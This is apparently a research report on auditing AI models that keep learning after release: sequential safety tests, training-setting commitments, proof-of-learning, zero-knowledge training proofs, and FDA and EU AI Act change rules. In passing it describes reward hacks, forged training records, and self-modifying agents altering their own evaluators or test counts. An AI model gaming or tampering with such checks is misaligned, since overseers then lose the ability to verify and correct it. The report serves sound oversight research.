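The paired test accepted 95 updates and none broke the requirements, but it missed 60.4% of its opportunities. Mixing old examples into the training worked much better here. It broke the requirements in 5.9% of updates, always because the robot had gained too little on the new task. So in this simulation the test added little safety over good training and greatly reduced learning.

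With more trials, the paired test missed fewer opportunities to accept an update. When the researchers gave every rule the same stream of 256 candidates, the paired test accepted none with 200 trials per update, 81 with 2,000 and 229 with 20,000, missing only 4 of 233 opportunities at the highest number. But the simulation was also easy because one candidate in each round left the old skills exactly as they were, so the two versions seldom differed on old tasks. An update to a language model would probably change many answers, and the paired test would then need more cases.

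Ma and Wu also point out that always comparing with the audited checkpoint can miss the loss of later gains. If a skill's success rate rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%, the last version is still within five points of the first. They therefore adopt a newly accepted version as the reference for an old task only if its L on that task is at least zero. The reference can then improve but not get worse, apart from the permitted error. This also prevents what *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls bio-creep, in which each approved version is slightly worse than the one before. In that paper's simulations, bio-creep was frequent under simple approval rules.

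### Fresh cases and changing use

Tran (2026), in *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics*, proves a guarantee for a series of audits of a model that keeps changing. For one kind of harm, scored from 0 to 1, it has the form

$$R_t\le\hat R_t+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha_t)}{2m_t}}+\Delta_t$$

R is the average harm in actual use at audit t, and R̂ is the average the auditor observed in m cases. The middle term allows for chance variation in the sample, where α is this audit's share of the total permitted error. The last term, Δ, is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the test cases and the cases the model meets in use. With probability at least 1 minus the total permitted error, the inequality holds at every audit.

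The proof requires the developer to fix the candidate before anyone draws the test cases. Each case is then informative because the candidate would have been the same whichever case was drawn. If the developer has trained the model on the cases, a perfect result may show only that it memorised the answers.

Choosing among candidates after seeing their results causes a subtler version of the problem. A model that does harm in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. If a developer tries 14 such models on the same 300 cases, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one has a clean record is slightly over one half. Reporting only that model's result therefore shows very little. A stricter error level for each candidate would solve this if the candidates were fixed in advance, but it would not help against a model that had learned the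 answers.

Fresh test cases do not protect against a change in use. If 2% of users' requests are of a kind the test did not include, in the worst case all of them could lead to harm, and a 1% bound on harm in the test would become a 3% bound in use. An auditor can't guarantee less than 1% harm in use if the shift Δ is 1% or more, however many cases the test includes. For a limit of one in 10,000, even a shift of 0.01% is too much, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that real use had shifted less than that. Tran warns against setting an unknown Δ to zero for convenience.

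Updates can themselves cause such a shift. For example, a coding model that gets better at databases will attract more questions about them. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that edit themselves. Its method estimates how much each edit changes the cases the agent meets and widens the margin of error to match. Before release, though, no one has data on how users will respond to an update.

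### What 437 tests would cost

The simplest safety test requires that the model cause no harm in any of n fresh cases. If its true harm rate is p, it passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep that probability at or below α for every model with a harm rate of p or more, the auditor needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With p at 1% and α at 5%, testing a single update requires n = 299 cases. At Composer's maximum rate of 437 updates a quarter, an auditor who accepted a 5% error on each test could expect to wrongly pass about 22 updates if all were just over the limit. To keep the chance of any wrong pass in the quarter to 5%, the auditor can divide that 5% equally among the tests, which allows each an error of 0.05/437, or about 0.00011. Each test then needs about 900 cases.

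| Harm rate to rule out | Cases for a single update | Cases for each of 437 updates | Total with fresh cases every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 900 | 395,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 9,100 | 4 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 91,000 | 40 million |

Testing for a harm rate a hundred times smaller requires about a hundred times as many cases. The number of updates has less effect on the size of a single test, because that size depends on the logarithm of the error level, but it greatly affects the total number of cases across all updates.

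An equal split works only if the auditor knows the number of updates in advance. Ma and Wu and Tran instead make each share inversely proportional to the square of the update's number, so the shares never add up to more than the total. For a 1% harm rate, the first test would then need about 350 cases and the 437th about 1,560.

These figures are low because they assume no failures and use the exact probability. With the general formula in Tran's theorem, ruling out a 1% harm rate at the same error level would take about 45,000 cases per update, even with no failures and no shift in use.

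A zero-failure test also rejects many acceptable models. A model with a harm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have about a 1% chance of passing 900 cases. To pass nine times out of ten, a model would need a harm rate of about one in 8,600. Allowing some failures means the test rejects fewer acceptable models but needs more cases. For a single update, allowing one failure raises the number of cases from 299 to 473.

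The auditor could use fewer cases by limiting the share of accepted updates that are bad, as Gao and colleagues do, instead of the chance that any accepted update is bad. That makes sense when a bad update causes only a small loss of ability. But 5% of 437 accepted updates is about 22, which is a lot if each one makes the model more willing to help with an attack.

Reusing a secret set of test cases would reduce the number needed far more. Suppose the developer learns only whether each update passed, and the series stops at the first failure. While every update passes, the results don't affect which candidate comes next, so the test cases remain independent of the candidates. The same 900 cases could then test all 437 updates, which would otherwise require 395,000 cases. After a failure, the auditor would need a new set. This works only if the cases stay secret and never enter the training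 data. A certified region would require even less testing. If every model in the region provably passed the same 300 cases, no later update inside it would need testing for that requirement.

### Who supplies the cases

A computer can easily run 900 prompts every five hours, but judging the answers is harder. A person who took one minute for each answer would need 15 hours, three times the interval between updates. An automated judge is faster but makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, a test of 91,000 cases would produce about 91 false failures, and no model would pass. The guarantee would also not cover any kind of harm that the judge overlooked.

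Real user requests are the most natural source of test cases because they match current use. But most are harmless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a random sample of 900 will contain about one, so the auditor needs a separate collection to test refusals. Programmers may also object to sending their code to an outside auditor.

The developer would have to set the test requests aside at random before training on the rest. Even then, the same programmer may ask nearly the same question twice, with one copy going to training and the other to the test. Splitting by user or by project would reduce this problem but leave fewer independent cases.

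An outside auditor can write test cases that the developer has never seen. This works well for testing dangerous requests, where the auditor wants to cover known threats, but the results don't directly give the rate of harm in everyday use. Good cases can also be scarce. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) notes that large, high-quality test sets are often hard to obtain in medicine, where developers may want to update approved software under a plan agreed with the regulator. Its methods for reusing a test set require the developer to specify a hypothetical online learning procedure in advance, so committing to learning settings also has a statistical use.

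Another language model could easily write millions of cases, but adding cases does not correct wrong assumptions about users. Ma and Wu tested a similar situation with a robot simulator that left out part of the physics, and drawing new simulated cases did not reduce the error. After 256 rounds of searching for a good policy, the success rate in the simulator was about 41 percentage points higher than the true rate when the search reused the same cases, and about 42 points higher when it drew new ones each time.

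Test cases stop being fresh once the model learns from them, no matter who wrote them. If learning stays on during the test, the prompts and the reactions to the answers can go straight into the next update. Switching learning off, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose for their evaluations, prevents this only if the developer also keeps the test conversations out of later training data. An auditor who tests through the public interface has to either trust the developer to do that or use new cases every time.

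The rules of the test also need protection, particularly from an agent that can retrain and replace its own model. *SGM* (2025), a proposal for agents that modify themselves, prevents the agent from changing the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the allowed error earlier tests have used. A restart must not reset the count of tests. If a developer started a new count with every product name, it could claim a 5% error rate each time while the chance that it had released at least one harmful update kept growing.

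## Committing to a training procedure and proving that it was followed

Testing every new version is expensive, and a test only shows how that version behaves. A developer can also make promises about how the model will learn. It needs only a hash to commit to particular settings, but proving that the released weights came from those settings is much harder. Researchers have so far worked on such proofs mainly for pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text) and for single fine-tuning jobs.

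### A commitment to four settings

A developer who publishes the hash of one settings file has to reveal the whole file to prove any line of it. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, lets the developer reveal one entry at a time. Suppose the settings are a learning rate of 0.00001, a clipping limit of 1, 1,000 steps, and a list of trainable weights that covers only the last four layers. The developer attaches a separate long random number to each setting and hashes each pair:

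$$h_1=H(\text{learning rate},s_1)\quad h_2=H(\text{clipping limit},s_2)\quad h_3=H(\text{steps},s_3)\quad h_4=H(\text{list},s_4)$$

The developer then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left:

$$h_{12}=H(h_1,h_2)\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3,h_4)\qquad \text{root}=H(h_{12},h_{34})$$

The developer publishes the root before learning starts. If an auditor later asks for the clipping limit, the developer hands over the limit, s₂, h₁ and h₃₄. The auditor uses these to recompute h₂, h₁₂ and the root, then compares that root with the published one. If the developer had since changed the limit to 10, the roots would not match. The other three settings stay secret. Each setting needs its own random number, because an auditor who received a shared one with the clipping limit could use it to guess the other settings.

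This proof takes two extra hashes. In a tree with a million entries it would take only 20, so a developer can also commit to a large set of training conversations and later show that a particular conversation was in the set.

The tree would need more than four entries. It should include the reward code and the rules for discarding data, as Composer's two reward hacks showed. It should also include the optimizer's internal state, because many optimizers carry over averages from earlier steps, and the same settings with different averages give a different update.

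### How far the settings let the weights move

In plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient. If the developer clips every gradient to a length of at most c, no step can be longer than ηc. The total distance after N steps is greatest when all of them point the same way, so

$$\lVert\theta_N-\theta_0\rVert\le\eta cN=10^{-5}\times1\times1{,}000=0.01$$

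This limit holds for any training data, including data from an attacker. In a model with 7 billion weights, a distance of 0.01 could mean that every weight moved by about 0.0000001, or that a single weight moved by 0.01 and the rest didn't change.

N has to include every step since the audit. If the count restarted with each release, 437 releases could move the weights a distance of 4.37 without breaking the commitment.

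The limit is looser with methods that developers use in practice, such as weight decay and LoRA. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, whatever the data. This can move the weights by up to an extra ηλR per step, where R is the greatest length that the weight vector reaches. With LoRA, clipping applies to the gradients of the thin matrices A and B, but the original matrix changes by their product multiplied by a scaling factor s. If B starts at zero and A starts with length a, this change is at most sρ(a + ρ), where ρ = ηcN.

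Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, loosens the limit most because, like AdamW, it largely undoes the clipping. The most that one step can move any one weight is

$$\eta\cdot\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)(1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2)}}\approx7.3\,\eta$$

where β₁ and β₂ set how far back Adam's running averages of the gradients reach, with common values of 0.9 and 0.999. The total distance also grows with the square root of the number of weights, n.

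The table applies these limits to the settings above. It assumes 7 billion weights with a typical size of 0.02, so the weight vector has a length of about 1,700. The LoRA row is for a single rank-1 adapter with a = 1 and the scaling factor of 256 from the replication by Rao and colleagues.

| Learning rule | Limit on distance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent with clipping | ηcN | 0.01 |
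| The same with weight decay, λ = 0.1 | ηN(c + λR) | 1.7 |
| Rank-1 LoRA, plain gradient descent | sρ(a + ρ) | 2.6 |
| Adam without weight decay | 7.3 ηN√n | 6,100 |

Adam's limit on how far the weights can move is greater than the length of the weight vector itself, so it rules out almost nothing. In real training runs, the weights move much less because successive steps partly cancel, but the settings don't guarantee this cancellation.

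Weight decay would limit the total change if it pulled the weights towards the audited checkpoint instead of towards zero. Plain gradient descent with clipping could then take them no further than c/λ from the checkpoint, however many steps it made. With the values above, that distance is 10. A developer using any optimizer could also add a rule that moves the weights back whenever they go beyond a fixed distance from the checkpoint. An auditor who has both sets of weights can measure the distance directly, so deriving a limit from the settings is useful mainly when the developer won't show the weights to anyone.

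### What the data still decide

The settings limit the length of the path, but the data determines its direction. In the policy-gradient formula for Composer's simulated training, the update is proportional to R − b, the reward minus the baseline. If users reward exactly what they used to punish, R − b changes sign and the first step goes the opposite way. Two copies of a model with the same committed settings could therefore learn from different users and end up 0.02 apart, one more careful about security and the other less, while both stay within 0.01 of the audited checkpoint.

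A radius of 0.01 also does not guarantee similar behaviour, since small updates can have wide effects. It would if the whole ball of that radius lay inside a certified region. In the box method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, every weight's interval would have to extend at least 0.01 in both directions. The commitment would then replace checking the weights after each update, but only for models small enough to certify.

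### Learning rate times switching period

How long the data keep changing the model in the same direction also matters. In *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, Skriloff (2026) trained a small network, alternating between two tasks every T steps. The tasks used the same 128 inputs, each labeled yes or no, but the labels differed for a fraction r of them. The experiment covered 27 pairs of tasks, six learning rates and six switching periods, with ten trials of each combination, for a total of 9,720 runs.

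Skriloff measured forgetting as the swing in the network's score on the first task over a full cycle. Under some assumptions, and for small learning rates, the swing is at most about

$$a\,\bigl(e^{\,r\eta TM}-1\bigr)$$

where a is the score at the start of the cycle and M reflects how strongly training on one task affects the other. The learning rate and the switching period appear only as the product ηT, so halving one and doubling the other leaves the limit unchanged. In the experiments, disagreement between the tasks accounted for about 50% of the variation in forgetting (measured on a logarithmic scale), the learning rate for 22% and the switching period for 13%.

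In this paper, plasticity means doing well on both tasks throughout the cycle, which is narrower than readiness to change. The network did this best at an intermediate value of the product ηT. When ηT was too small, the network did poorly on both tasks, and when it was too large, the network forgot each task while learning the other. The best value fell as the tasks disagreed more, dropping by a little over half when the disagreement doubled.

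So for a product that learns from its users, committing to a learning rate fixes only one of the two factors. The other is how long one kind of feedback lasts, for example when many customers move to a new programming framework in the same month. A developer can shorten such runs by mixing in older data, and could commit to a rule for doing so. But the formula is a rough guide even for a small network. The proof assumes that the score on the first task falls steadily while the network trains on the second, which was true in 97.5% of the phases Skriloff checked. M is also hard to estimate. Smaller tests with Adam and with networks of other sizes gave similar results, though Skriloff presents them only as consistency checks.

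### Proof-of-learning

To prove that it kept its commitment, a developer needs training records that someone else can check.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed such a record in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), though their aim was to let the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it. During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps, together with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and hashes of those examples. The developer then encrypts the record for the checker, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

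The checker first examines the starting weights. If they are supposed to be random, a statistical test shows whether they could have come from the stated distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, which creates what the paper calls a chain of trust. Next, the checker finds the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, loads the weights saved before each one, repeats the k steps and compares the result with the weights saved afterward. They only have to match within a tolerance, because the same training gives slightly different numbers on different chips.

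The chain of trust would suit a model that learns in use, since the proof for each update could start from the previous version. But the probabilities of passing each check multiply, so a false accusation becomes more likely as the chain grows. If each honest update passed 99.9% of the time, a developer would have only about a 65% chance of getting through 437 honest updates without a false accusation.

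*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) reports that later papers showed faked records could pass the original checks. One weakness is that each replay starts from a saved checkpoint, so errors within the tolerance can build up from one segment to the next. Another is that checking only the largest changes leaves the small ones unexamined. The method's designers chose the largest changes because they expected a forger's errors to show up there, but an auditor looking for a harmful update has no reason to expect it to be large.

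Random selection fixes this last problem, as long as the developer can't alter the record after learning which parts the checker has picked. *ReplayAudit* (2026) notes that VeriML, another system from 2021, already committed to each training step and then proved a random selection of them. In *OVIG* (2026), the company doing the training publishes a Merkle root of its saved states before anyone draws the segments to replay.

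The original security argument is that a forger who lacks the true records would need at least as much computation as the real training took. But a developer under audit has those records and, as Shavit points out, might do a second training run to hide what happened in the first. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) adds a more basic limit, from work on reinforcement learning. An intact chain of hashes shows that nobody has altered the record, and an exact replay shows that it can be regenerated, but even together they don't show that the claimed training procedure produced it.

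### Training transcripts

Shavit's proposal ties the record to firmware on AI chips that the developer doesn't control. The firmware would copy the weights in a chip's memory at random moments and store a hash of them. If the moments were predictable, the developer could put different weights in memory just beforehand. The proposal is meant for governments that want to enforce rules on very large training runs, possibly through treaties like those on nuclear material.

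The developer would keep a training transcript of the settings, the data in order and the intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would take the hashes of the weights recorded by a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript of the training that led to each one. They would replay segments on a cluster that both sides trust, so that the data and the weights never leave it. The chip could also log a hash of the settings and the data at the start of training. At that point the developer can't know which weights the chip will later record, so it can't construct a false transcript to match them.

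Shavit says it is "not obvious" how to extend this commitment to online reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. Composer's live loop has this difficulty. The developer could still commit to the settings at the start and to each batch of data just before using it, but it could choose each batch to suit its purpose before committing to it.

The proposal also leaves out small-scale training, although Shavit acknowledges that fine-tuning an existing large model can do serious harm. Short updates are hard to catch even on chips with the firmware. In Shavit's examples, a chip records its memory about once every ten days, so it would have a 2% chance of recording during a five-hour update. Using many chips would leave more traces. Recording more often would too, but it would also interrupt the training more often.

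In 2023, Shavit did not have a secure way of checking a transcript and left finding one to later research.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to show that it had followed its committed settings while keeping the settings, the data and the weights secret. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that this is much harder for training than for a single answer from a model, because training takes far more computation, each step depends on the one before, and much of it is random.

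*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for verifying the pre-training of the largest models. It checks random parts of the calculation instead of proving all of it.

1. **Prior commitment.** The developer publishes one hash that covers a full description of a training step, a Merkle root of the dataset and a Merkle root of the starting weights. The auditor then picks some examples at random, and the developer runs one step on them and proves that it followed the description.
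2. **Step hashes.** At every training step, the computers calculate Merkle roots of six intermediate results in each layer. Each step's record includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can later change a step without changing all the records after it.
3. **Network observation.** A device that belongs to the auditor hashes the traffic on the cables between the machines. Without this, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place.
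4. **Challenge.** Once that part of the chain is final, the auditor chooses a step, one of its intermediate results and some random entries in it.
5. **Replay.** The developer loads the stored weights, repeats the step and passes the requested numbers to a proof program. The program confirms that they match the earlier hashes and that the arithmetic is right, and it produces a proof that reveals none of them.

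With 4,605 random entries, the auditor would almost certainly notice an error that affected at least 1% of the entries, since the chance of missing it would be at most 0.99^4605, or about 10⁻²⁰. If the error affected only one entry in a million, the auditor would miss it more than 99% of the time.

The design can also enforce limits on running totals. For example, a developer could commit to a maximum number of steps, and every proof would include the count so far. If the count continued from one release to the next, the developer could not restart N with each release.

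Replay has to reproduce every bit, so the computers must do arithmetic in a fixed order, which slows them down. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply the same range to Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, and add an estimated 0.5% to 1.5% for hashing. The total is roughly 2% to 10%, or $2 million to $10 million on a training run that costs $100 million. One copy of the weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy from each of the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. To check older steps, the developer would have to keep more copies or recreate them from saved checkpoints.

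These figures are estimates, and nobody has built the system. The paper lists 13 open problems and estimates that a working prototype would take about three years. The riskiest problem is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that yields the gradients, for a full language model in the number format that chips use. If such a proof is impossible, the researchers would have to redesign the protocol. Hardware faults are also a problem, because a single silent calculation error looks the same as tampering, and the paper estimates that a run of this size would have 100 to 1,000 of them.

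In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

### How many steps to check

Replaying everything would cost as much as the training itself, so all these methods depend on sampling. If a developer altered K of M steps and the auditor replays m of them, chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one altered step is

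$$1-\binom{M-K}{m}\Big/\binom{M}{m}\;\approx\;1-\Bigl(1-\frac{m}{M}\Bigr)^{K}$$

The table gives the results for a run of 10,000 steps, assuming that a replay always exposes an altered step.

| Altered steps | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |

If replaying a step takes as much computation as running it did, 300 checks add 3% to the run's computation, 2,600 add 26%, and searching for a single altered step nearly doubles it. Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer who broke the rules throughout the run, for instance by using ten times the promised learning rate, but bad at catching one who broke them only once.

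A limit on the size of each step makes up for some of this. In the plain gradient-descent example, no step that follows the procedure is longer than 0.00001. An auditor with the saved weights can measure every step by subtraction, which takes much less computation than replaying it, and reject any that are too long. To move the weights by 0.001 (a hundredth of the total permitted over 10,000 steps), a cheating developer would then have to alter at least 100 steps, and 300 random replays would find at least one of them 95% of the time. Ten altered steps would probably go unnoticed, but they could move the weights by only 0.0001. With Adam, the limit on each step is too loose for this to work.

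Replaying a training step checks the calculation of the update but not the data used. A step that trained on a conversation in which a user had rewarded insecure code would pass if the update was calculated correctly.

### Proofs for models that learn in use

None of these papers applies its proofs to a released model that keeps learning from its users. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list reinforcement learning as an open problem because the model generates its own training examples. They suggest committing to the random seeds, so that a checker can regenerate the model's attempts from its weights. They also suggest starting with tasks that a fixed program can score, such as code with tests. That would cover Composer's simulated training better than its live loop, because a checker could regenerate the code Composer wrote but not the programmer's decision about whether to keep it.

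Proofs of fine-tuning are closer to what is needed for a model that keeps learning after an audit. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof for methods that train only a small part of a model. According to its security argument, the proof fails if the developer changes the hyperparameters or skips an update, which is what a commitment to learning settings needs. The obstacle is how long the proofs take. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, another system for fine-tuning, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a single prover could prove about 72 steps in five hours.

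Replay without zero-knowledge proofs is much faster. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that signs a record of every training step and replays a random sample of the steps. On a model with 2 billion weights, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Each record includes hashes of the data used in that step, so the developer doesn't have to know all the data before training starts, and an auditor can later ask whether a particular conversation was used. To save time, the system hashes only a random projection of the weights. Liu and Sharma prove that a change that doesn't show up in the projection must alter many weights at once, which makes the random replays more likely to catch it.

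That speed depends on Liu and Sharma's strong assumption that the developer can't forge the behaviour of the program that signs the records, or modify the program without invalidating the record. The program runs on the developer's own computers, and they protect it by disguising its code. A company with a product to defend might have more reason to break this protection than researchers who want credit for an honest result.

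The method in *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) comes nearest to an anchored bound. It proves only that the new weights are close to a committed original, not how the developer trained them. "Close" can mean that the total distance is below a limit, that the change has a low rank, as with LoRA, or that only a few weights have changed. If the original were the audited checkpoint, every new version could come with such a proof, and nobody would need to check the chain of earlier updates. The researchers tested a prototype on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and state that the method doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour.

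The proof of total distance multiplies the change in the weights by random lists of +1s and −1s and checks that every result is small. The published outline of its security argument appears to use a probability inequality the wrong way round. With a distance limit of 1 and an error level of 5%, the paper's formulas call for 12 random lists. An update slightly beyond the distance the theorem is supposed to rule out would then pass about 84% of the time if it were spread evenly over many weights. Using more lists and adding up the squares of the results should fix this, because each square equals the squared distance on average.

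Even a perfect proof of training would not prove where the feedback came from. A developer could fabricate positive reactions from users who don't exist, commit to them and train on them exactly as promised. To rule that out, someone other than the developer would have to vouch for the reactions. For example, each customer's editing software could sign the feedback it sends. The signatures would show an auditor which customers had sent feedback, which some customers may not want. They also would not stop real customers from rewarding the wrong behavior.

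## Change plans approved in advance: US medical devices and the EU AI Act

A proof of training can show that a developer kept its promises, but someone has to decide beforehand which promises are good enough. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes that decision for medical devices. A manufacturer that expects to retrain a device's software can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without seeking authorisation again. The European Union's AI Act has a similar but much shorter rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn.

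### The three parts of a US plan

Manufacturers generally need a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress made an exception for changes that follow an authorised plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to put in one, and the August 2025 edition of the guidance keeps the same three parts:

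- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. It states whether software or a person will put the change into effect, whether every device will change in the same way, and how often the manufacturer expects to update.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the pass marks.
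- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of them all.

The FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test, and every change must keep the device within its intended use. This guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can propose another way to meet the law. Once the FDA authorises a plan, however, a device that departs from it generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

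### A patient monitor with fewer false alarms

One of the guidance's six invented examples is intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm at the onset of a dangerous instability. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms. The FDA only summarises this change, and a real plan would need much more detail. The summary includes one limit: the software's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, may not fall more than a fixed margin below the original device's.

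If s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and m the margin, with 0 for the original device and 1 for the retrained one, the new version has to satisfy

$$s_1-s_0>-m\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_1-f_0<0$$

The test results have to support both statements statistically. The FDA doesn't specify the numbers, but suppose the original model detects exactly 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points. A retrained model that detected 89.5% in the test would pass if the confidence interval ran from 88.2% to 90.8%. If a smaller test gave the same 89.5% with an interval from 87.4% to 91.6%, the model would fail because the interval extends below 88%.

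Under the protocol, developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the model, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. A manufacturer that plans to reuse test data must explain how it will avoid learning from the results. It must also compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which guards against gradual decline and the loss of later gains.

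If the retrained monitor passes, the manufacturer records the change, updates the labelling and informs users. If it fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if an analysis shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. But the manufacturer does that analysis, and every repeat gives an inadequate model another chance to pass by luck.

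The FDA does not provide an impact assessment for the monitor. The manufacturer would presumably have to weigh the benefit of fewer needless interruptions for staff against the risk of missing a patient in trouble, and consider whether retraining could make the alarm less reliable for some groups of patients.

In a variation on the example, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, which the old version could not do. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. So an unplanned ability leads to a new review if the manufacturer notices it and wants to claim it. The example does not cover a manufacturer that fails to notice the ability, which is the more worrying case for a general-purpose model like the hypothetical CodeBot.

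In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows. But it has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the right answer in each test case) from the one in its protocol. That difference alone means the manufacturer needs a new submission, even if the retrained software performs well.

### Where the reference point stays

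Manufacturers can also get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. If the predicate has changed under a plan, US law requires a comparison with the version the FDA authorised before those changes. A competitor therefore can't use the changed version as the baseline for further changes.

This is close to an anchored bound, with the authorised version as the anchor. The anchor moves when the FDA clears a later submission that includes the changes. In reviewing that submission, the FDA looks at how the device now performs but does not intend to re-examine each change made under the plan. Changing the plan itself is harder, because a manufacturer that wants different pass marks or a different retraining method will generally have to submit the device and the revised plan for review.

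### Devices that update themselves

The guidance covers what the FDA calls continuous learning, in which software changes the model automatically. The FDA says it will consider plans for such devices, but describes the area as evolving and the devices as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set "guardrails" on the range of automatic updates and discuss them with the agency early.

The guidance names no authorised device that learns continuously in use, though one may exist. In all six of its examples, the manufacturer develops a change, tests it and then releases it as a fixed version. A device that learned continuously would need either an automatic test before each change took effect or a certified region in which every possible version was acceptable.

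A plan may also allow a device to change differently at each hospital, but the manufacturer must then describe the local conditions that justify the differences. The ventilator software, for example, adapts to a group of patients at particular sites. Each local version would need its own evidence, and a single hospital may have too few such patients to provide much. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will monitor updated devices and whether it has a plan for returning them to an earlier version.

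### What the EU AI Act allows a learning system to change

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets those requirements. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, but medical devices that count as high-risk need an outside assessor.

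A substantial modification requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by Daniel Schnurr, explains that under Article 3(23) a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. CERRE is a research centre on European regulation, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series that includes this paper.

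Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act has a rule for systems that continue to learn. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which gives part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed these changes at that time.

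It is unclear what counts as determining in advance what a system will learn from future users. Nobody can specify the future weights, but a provider could specify a range of performance, a retraining procedure or a limit on change. Nothing in the Act establishes which of these would be enough. The documentation has to describe the planned changes in detail and the technical means of keeping the system compliant, but there is no list of required contents like the FDA's. CERRE reads the rule as protecting only changes that stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment.

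CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, because a broader definition lets them change more later without a new one. In the US, an FDA reviewer can object to a vague plan before the device goes on sale. A European provider that assesses its own hiring system has no such reviewer before sale, although the authorities can investigate later.

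If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15(4) also requires its provider to design it to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The provider also has to counteract any such feedback loops. Suppose a hiring system wrongly gives low scores to applicants from one college. Recruiters don't interview them, so the system never gets evidence that they would have done well, and the next update may lower their scores further. This could happen at a constant learning rate, and measured accuracy might even rise because the wrongly rejected applicants never appear in the results.

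None of this has been tested in practice yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, machinery and toys. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

### Routine updates and chains of systems

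CERRE illustrates the uncertainty with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion, and adds an analysis of video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. The retailer would then become the provider of a new high-risk system, with all the duties this involves. Other changes are harder to classify:

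- The retailer retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off, using controls the vendor supplied. The code and the training data stay the same, but the risks may not.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, which significantly affects its accuracy.

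A new assessment may be less burdensome than it sounds. CERRE cites the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. An engineer can usually identify those aspects in a machine with separate parts, but this is much harder in a neural network. For example, training on harmless medical questions and school mathematics has made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

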